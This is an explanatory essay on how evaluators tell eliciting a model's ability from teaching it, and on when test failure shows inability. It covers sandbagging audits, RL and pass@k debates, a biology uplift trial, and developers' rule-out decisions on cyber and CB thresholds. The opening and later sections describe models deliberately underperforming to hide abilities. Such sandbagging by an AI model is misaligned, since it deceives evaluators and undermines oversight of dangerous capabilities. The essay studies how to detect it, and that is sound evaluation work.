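Evaluators also hope that fine-tuning will recover the performance of a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden abilities. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task fully restored the hidden performance on it. On one set of security challenges, however, training evidently did more than restore the hidden ability. It raised the score by about 35 percentage points, while the password that unlocked the ability raised it by only 13.

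Models with no hidden ability sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the demonstrated moves. The researchers also kept the stage of training with the highest score on each evaluation, so a lucky score can look like an improvement. A gain after one demonstration therefore doesn't prove that a model had a hidden ability.

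### How much the model had to learn

Since the number of examples is only a rough guide to how much a model has learned, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the information itself. Their quantity, the excess description length, is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L).

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the final model's average loss on new examples. The loss in bits is −log₂(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

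Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits, and both reach a loss of 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. One model's loss falls to 0.2 after a single example and stays there, so its loss above 0.2, summed over all the examples, is 1.8 bits. The other's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, and the same sum is about 900 bits. The two models have the same loss before and after training, but the second had to learn far more.

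Donoway and colleagues explain how one example can be enough. "What is 2 + 2?" has several reasonable replies, including "4" and "a simple addition problem". A model that can already add needs only one example to learn which kind of reply the evaluator wants. But a quick gain may also come from learning the answer format, so they recommend calculating the measure from the answer alone, without the surrounding words. The result also depends on the training settings, which should be the same for all models being compared.

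*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several families of language models and finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits how many parameters fine-tuning can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters produced up to half the improvement from full fine-tuning. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold only 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. That seems too little to contain a new ability, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

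### Predicting what larger models will do

Fine-tuning weak models can also help predict when an ability will appear in stronger ones. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied saved copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. With only a few examples in the prompt, scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed near the floor until pre-training loss fell below a threshold. When the models were fine-tuned on the task, scores started to rise at a higher loss, which means the ability showed up in weaker models. More fine-tuning data raised the threshold further.

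The researchers describe the score as

A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is now the pre-training loss, E is the threshold, A is the slope and B is the score at the floor. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k(log D)^α + C.

They estimate the constants from weak models fine-tuned on different amounts of data, then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose the loss threshold is 2.2 with 4,096 examples, 2.1 with 1,024 and 2.0 with 256. If it keeps falling by 0.1 each time the data is cut to a quarter, it will be 1.7 with four examples. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.9 could then predict that the ability will appear with ordinary prompting once the loss falls below 1.7.

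On all four benchmarks the researchers tested, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. In some cases, the prediction needed only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. However, the researchers already knew the true thresholds, and a factor of four is small when scores can stay flat over a hundredfold increase in compute. The method also needs some fine-tuned models that score above the floor, because otherwise there is no threshold to extend. And since whether a model of a given size learns a task can depend on chance, a forecast based on one training run may be wrong for the next.

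### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has greatly improved models' scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more often. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, to compare models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

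The curves can cross in a simple case. Suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model always solves 80% of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 80% and the original about 5%. After 32 attempts the original model is slightly ahead, and after 128 it has solved nearly every problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made correct solutions more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning, and that some rare solutions disappeared. "Disappeared" may be too strong, since a trained model with a 0.1% chance on each remaining problem would solve only about 12% of them in 128 attempts.

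The original models may also have guessed some answers. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the original model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On problems from a harder school competition, it did so for five of six, excluding one unclear case.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies that pass@k is the wrong measure because it counts correct answers even when the reasoning is faulty. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be right. By that measure, training helped at every value of k. Yue's manual check covered too few problems to rule out widespread guessing in mathematics. But guessing can hardly explain why the original models also overtook the trained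 ones in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes the unit tests. CoT-Pass@K depends on marking the reasoning accurately, which is harder than checking a final answer.

Another reply comes from Liu and colleagues (2025), who trained a model for much longer than usual. They argue that the pattern appears only in fields where the original model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can expand reasoning in others. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes this argument but finds that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a model can solve, including outside mathematics. Yue and colleagues do not claim that the limit is permanent, and they suggest that more training and repeated interaction with an environment could overcome it.

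*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model in standard training learns nothing from problems it never solves. It proposes that training has truly expanded a model's ability if the trained model solves problems the original could not solve with the same large number of attempts. This criterion is reasonable, but a few such problems are weak evidence. A model that fails a problem 1,024 times in a row could still have a 0.1% success rate on it, so some problems that seem newly solvable may be ones the original model could already solve, but rarely.

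The evidence suggests that the training methods of 2025 mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, at least in mathematics and programming. Even that can be a large change for an evaluator, because if a model solves a dangerous task once in 500 attempts and a program can check for success, reinforcement learning might make it succeed routinely.

### Telling eliciting from teaching

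An evaluator can combine three kinds of evidence: how many examples the model needs, whether it improves on tasks unlike the examples, and how a control model that lacks the ability responds to the same training. For the 50 invented programming tasks, the control could be a model of similar size and general skill that has seen almost no code. The evaluator would fine-tune both models on the same solved tasks and test them on others.

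| Result of the same fine-tuning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A few examples raise the model's score, even on unfamiliar kinds of program, and the control stays at 0 | The model already had the ability |
| A few examples raise both scores | The examples supplied a shortcut, or the tasks need little programming ability |
| The model needs thousands of examples, and so does the control | The training taught the ability |
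| The model needs hundreds of examples and the control needs thousands | The model had part of the ability and learned the rest |
| Neither score rises | The model lacks the ability, or the training was unsuitable |

Improvement on unfamiliar tasks does not prove that a model had hidden ability unless it is compared with an ordinary model. In Taylor's experiments, training an ordinary model on one programming task raised its score on a set of reasoning problems by 10 points, although nobody had hidden any ability in it. A lack of improvement on unfamiliar tasks does not rule out hidden ability either, since training on other tasks failed to restore an ability that the researchers had hidden on only one task.

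Researchers can build a control by removing the relevant material from a model's pre-training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) does this for medicine while trying to preserve related knowledge such as biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares filtered and unfiltered models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Before fine-tuning, the model trained without viral proteins had a rank correlation with laboratory measurements on such proteins that was 0.116 lower than the unfiltered model's. After both had the same fine-tuning, the gap was 0.063. The fine-tuning therefore taught the filtered model something, but the unfiltered model kept an advantage that must have come from its pre-training data.

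If neither model improves, the evaluator has to check the training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on answers written by a different model can damage abilities the trained model already had. Mixing in harmless answers that the trained model wrote itself prevented most of the loss. An evaluator can check for this damage by testing the model on tasks it could already do, both before and after fine-tuning. If those scores fall, the training may have caused the failure on the target task.

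## When failure on a test is evidence of inability

A model's failure, before or after fine-tuning, is evidence of inability to the extent that a model with the ability would have passed. Bayes' rule turns this into a number. Let π be the probability, judged before the test, that the ability is absent. Let s be the detection rate, the probability that the test registers the ability if the model has it. If a model without the ability always fails, then

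P(absent | failed) = π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − s)).

The denominator adds up the two ways to fail: the model lacks the ability, or it has the ability but the test doesn't detect it.

| Probability of absence before the test (π) | After failing a test with s = 60% | After failing a test with s = 95% | After failing a test with s = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 69% | 92% |
| 50% | 71% | 95% | 99% |
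| 90% | 96% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Two experts can draw different conclusions from the same failure without either making a mistake. One who has seen the model solve similar problems might start with a 10% probability that it lacks the ability, and another might start at 90%. If the evaluator publishes an estimate of s, each can use it to update their own probability.

The detection rate depends on how much ability the claim is about. Suppose that "the ability" means solving at least a share p of such tasks, and that there is a probability u that some fault, such as a broken scorer or an impossible format, blocks every success. For a model that solves exactly a share p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

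s = (1 − u)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

If a model that has the ability succeeds on 10% of attempts (p), it has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (n), provided no fault blocks success. If the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance of such a fault, the chance of detecting the ability (s) is only about 70%, and running 5,000 attempts would not raise it. Starting from a 50% chance that the model has the ability (π), a score of zero would then make it 77% likely that the model lacks it.

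### Several tests with the same fault

Suppose a model fails three tests, each of which detects the ability in 60% of capable models. If the tests miss independently, a capable model would fail all three only 6.4% of the time, and the probability that the model lacks the ability rises from 50% to 94%.

Suppose that all three tests run in the same harness, which has a 30% chance of blocking every success. When the harness works, each test detects the ability 86% of the time, so each still has a 60% detection rate. But a capable model would now fail all three about 30% of the time, so failing them all raises the probability that the model lacks the ability to only 77%, compared with 71% after a single failure. Failing a hundred more tests in that harness would leave the probability at 77%. Failing one more test with the same detection rate in an unrelated harness would raise it to 89%.

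Several models can also fail for the same reason. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied benchmarks that no longer distinguish the top models. They call such a benchmark saturated if its best scores are also close to the ceiling, and stagnated otherwise. Stagnation may result from a limit of the models, noise, or a test that isn't sensitive enough.

Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models divided by its standard error. Values of 0.9 or more count as "very high". If the top five models scored between 2% and 4% on 50 tasks, the index would be about 0.95, although they had solved almost nothing. Akhtar and colleagues warn that models with similarly low scores haven't solved the task. Those scores don't establish inability either, since the same fault may have stopped all the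 models.

### Checks on a score of zero

An evaluator can raise the detection rate, or find out how high it is, with a series of checks. The cheapest come first.

| Check | What it separates |
|---|---|
| Read the failed transcripts and re-mark the answers | Wrong answers from refusals and from right answers that the scorer rejected |
| Run a positive control, a system known to have the ability | A test that a capable system can pass from one that nothing can pass |
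| Remove demands one at a time, then all together | Lack of the ability from trouble with the format, time limit or tools |
| Try easier versions of the task | No ability from an ability below the level of the test |
| Allow more attempts and a larger budget | A model at its limit from one that needs more tries or more computation |
| Give a second test in another format | Inability from a fault peculiar to the first test |
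| Run an equivalence test | A success rate below the level that matters from one that is merely unobserved |

The invented model from earlier scored 0 on 50 programming tasks. The evaluator reads the transcripts and finds no refusals. Eight runs hit the thirty-minute limit. Four programs were in the wrong format, but they were still wrong when the evaluator ran them by hand, so the evaluator has so far found no successes that the scorer missed.

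For the positive control, the evaluator runs a second model that solves similar tasks in ordinary use. The second model passes 30 of the 50 tasks. On five of the other 20, its programs work but fail because the unit tests require a function name that the instructions didn't give. The evaluator adds the missing names to the instructions and reruns the first model, which still scores 0.

A control that passes the test shows that no fault blocks every system, but something could still block this particular model, such as a prompt layout it wasn't trained on. A control is also a weak check if it is far more capable than the claim requires. A human programmer can confirm that the scorer accepts good programs, but may easily cope with a format that makes a model fail. Chemists test an instrument by adding a small, known amount of the substance it should detect to a sample. The equivalent here is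 a model that can only just do the tasks.

Evaluators can also use controls to estimate s, though each control model counts only once, however many tasks it passes. If ten out of ten capable models score above zero, the 95% lower confidence limit on s is 74%. Raising that limit to 95% requires at least 59 capable models, all scoring above zero. Evaluators rarely have that many suitable models, although they can make some by hiding a known ability behind a password. They should also test a model known to lack the ability, because the formula assumes that such a model always fails.

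Next, the evaluator makes three changes one at a time, extending the time limit to two hours, relaxing the format, and allowing internet access with the solutions blocked. The score stays at 0 each time. The evaluator then makes all three changes together, in case the model faced more than one obstacle, and the score is still 0.

Easier versions of a task show where a model starts to succeed. The original tasks need about 300 lines of code, and the model solves 80% of similar tasks that need 10 lines, 40% of those that need 30, and 6% of those that need 100. A gradual decline like this suggests limited ability. If the model had solved 80% of tasks at every length up to 100 lines and none beyond that, the evaluator should have looked for an output limit, like the one that made the tallest Tower of Hanoi puzzles impossible.

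The evaluator then gives the model ten attempts at each original task, with ten times as many tokens. All 500 attempts fail. This doesn't show that the curve has levelled off, since the success rate could be rising but still too low to detect. The 100-line tasks are more informative. If the larger budget only raises the success rate on those from 6% to 6.5%, more computation probably won't help much with the longer tasks.

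A second test is most useful when it has little in common with the first. The evaluator takes 20 programs of about 300 lines from another source, deletes half of each, and uses a different harness to ask the model to complete them. A programmer checks the results and finds that none works. Completing a program isn't quite the same as writing one, so success wouldn't by itself have shown that the model could write a whole program. But these failures are unlikely to have the same technical cause as the first 50 failures.

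Finally, an evaluator can use an equivalence test to check whether the success rate is small enough to ignore. Statisticians use such tests because failing to find an effect doesn't show that the effect is negligible. The evaluator chooses the smallest ability of interest, here a 5% success rate on new tasks, and concludes that the model falls short only if the 95% upper limit on its success rate is below 5%. The 50 tasks gave a limit of 5.8%, which is slightly too high, and repeating them hasn't lowered it. If the model also failed nine more tasks drawn at random from the same population, the limit would fall just below 5%.

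A claim about several kinds of program usually needs more tasks than a claim about one, but overlap between the kinds can reduce the number. Wu and colleagues show that an evaluator can estimate the success rate on every kind from one shared pool of tasks by reweighting the results. The number of tasks needed grows with 1 + V, where V measures how far the kinds differ from the best shared pool. For ten equally important kinds with no tasks in common, 1 + V is 10, so sharing saves almost no tasks. If the kinds overlap enough to lower V to 1, the evaluator needs about a fifth as many.

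After all these checks, the evaluator might lower the estimated chance of a blocking fault from 30% to 3%. The 59-task test would then have a detection rate of about 97% for a model that would solve 10% of the tasks, and the probability that the ability is absent rises from 77% to 97%. The 3% is a judgement, and it has to include the chance that the model deliberately held back, for which fine-tuning is the better check. Among the limitations of its argument about misaligned models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. The evaluator can report that the model solves fewer than 5% of such tasks under the conditions tried, but not that it cannot program, since it solves most ten-line tasks.

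### A floor effect in a laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most carefully designed capability studies, but a floor effect left its main question open. The randomised trial tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work, so it measured the models' usefulness to people more than what the models can do alone. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without language models, and the other 77 could use both. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

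Four people with language models (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible both with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters and with models more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the other, a difference that a trial with about 75 people per group would detect 90% of the time. If 18.8% of the internet group had finished, the trial would also have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Only 6.6% did, which made a difference much harder to detect. If five people in the internet group finished, at least 13 in the other group had to finish for a statistically significant difference, but a doubling would produce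 about ten on average.

The trial had a 29% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is the total probability, given those rates, of all pairs of results that would have been significant at the 5% level on the test used, a one-sided Fisher's exact test. Hong and colleagues give a higher figure, about 36%, for a slightly smaller effect, a doubling of the odds. They may have used an approximate method, since the usual approximation also gives higher figures than the exact test when successes are so rare. Detecting a doubling 80% of the time would have taken more than 500 participants.

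With s = 29%, a non-significant result is weak evidence. If "no effect" and "a doubling" had been equally likely beforehand, the result would make "no effect" only about 58% likely. The counts of four and five are more informative than the verdict of non-significance. With the best-fitting baseline rate for each hypothesis, they are about 2.6 times as probable under "no effect" as under "a doubling", which would raise the probability of "no effect" to 72%.

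After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model to get more information from them. They estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that interval implies about a 13% chance that the true effect is a doubling or more. The trial would therefore fail an equivalence test with a doubling as the smallest effect of interest. The abstract's conclusion that the models "did not substantially increase" completion fairly describes what happened in the trial, but it is too strong as a claim about what the models can do.

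Partial credit showed a difference that the main outcome missed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models was ahead at 21 of them. The probability that the models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The 21 results aren't independent evidence, since anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. But a floor effect on the final outcome clearly hid some information about progress.

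The trial's results also depended on how well novices used the models. Although everyone had four hours of training, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. On the cell culture task, heavier users did no better than lighter ones, so more use alone might not have helped. Hong and colleagues accept that more proficient novices might have achieved more, and they warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about what newer ones can add.

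### Ruling out dangerous abilities

Developers' safety frameworks often reverse the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* has a category of "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations", where ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's scale of risks and safeguards. In a rule-out evaluation, the developer looks for evidence that a model lacks an ability, and may strengthen safeguards if it doesn't find any. Anthropic had already applied this reasoning to Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave the level of help with weapons described in its ASL-3 threshold, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards.

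OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026 over Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Its framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a high-level goal alone. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level. It cited expert assessments and preliminary evaluations from the previous few days, but gave no scores. That would be weak evidence that Astra had the ability, but ruling it out would have required tests that a Critical model would rarely fail. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements while it gathered more evidence.

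Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Because the solutions might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another set from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. In assessments led by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. These attacks are the strongest evidence because there were no published solutions for Astra to memorise. But the threshold requires success against "many" systems, and the announcement describes only these two targets from the expert-led assessments, so concluding that Astra met it still involves some judgement.

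In September, Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about a different ability. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model at CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not at CB-2, the threshold for help with novel ones. Across the evaluations, the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, and it didn't improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Identified weaknesses are better evidence than a low total score, because outsiders can ask whether the ability requires what the model did badly. But the argument relies heavily on the earlier verdict, and if the tests understated Mythos 5.1's ability, they may have understated Opus 5.5's too.

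An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the earlier model probably fell short of CB-2 but finds the evidence narrow. Most of it came from the model's failure to give good strategic judgement, original ideas and well-calibrated technical advice in exercises with experts. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

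The reviewers also question a sequence-design task in which the model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants had up to two or three hours. They estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times the resources. At the wages they quote, $150 to $250 an hour, anyone who worked for two hours or more had at least six times the model's resources. The reviewers ask Anthropic to allow more computation or show how the score changes with it, which would show whether the score has levelled off. They also object that no outside group appears to have verified the finding. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among that model's outside evaluators, but this answers the objection only if their work covered chemical and biological risks.

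A positive control is hard to arrange for CB-2 because evaluators have no AI model known to have the ability. They could mix in advice from human specialists of the rare kind that the threshold describes, and check that the graders rate it as good enough. If the graders rejected that advice too, the model's poor marks would be little evidence that it lacks the ability.

### Safety margins and their cost

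The acceptable probability of a hidden ability depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that missing a dangerous ability would be 100 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, and that the safeguards would prevent the harm. They are then worth adding whenever the probability that the model has the ability is above 1%. If the evaluator started at 50%, failure on a test with s = 95% lowers that probability to 4.8%, so the developer should add them. With s = 99%, it falls to about 1%, where the two choices are about equally good. If missing the ability were only five times as bad, the cut-off would be 20%, and failure on the first test would be enough to justify leaving out the safeguards.

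This is the main argument for a safety margin, which means adding safeguards before the evidence shows that a model needs them. The argument is strongest when the harm would be severe and a release can't be reversed. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its Claude Fable models, even though it judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2.

The safeguards also hinder some useful work. OpenAI expects its extra checks on Astra to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, and that organisations whose biological research is impeded have to apply for verified access. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut that model's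 biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. This suggests that many of the earlier blocks stopped harmless requests.

Treating every failure as hidden ability means setting s, the test's sensitivity, to 0 for every test. No result could then justify removing a safeguard, and a developer would gain nothing by paying for a more sensitive test. A model that fails ten-line programs would also face the same restrictions as one that narrowly fails the hardest tasks. A margin is easier to defend if the developer says in advance which result would narrow it and how sensitive the test must be.

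Without such a plan, a precaution can last a long time before anyone learns whether it was needed. Participants in Hong's trial could use Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with extra safeguards because of what it might add to a user's abilities. The trial tested ordinary laboratory skills, not Anthropic's threshold, and it could not rule out a doubling of success even on those skills.
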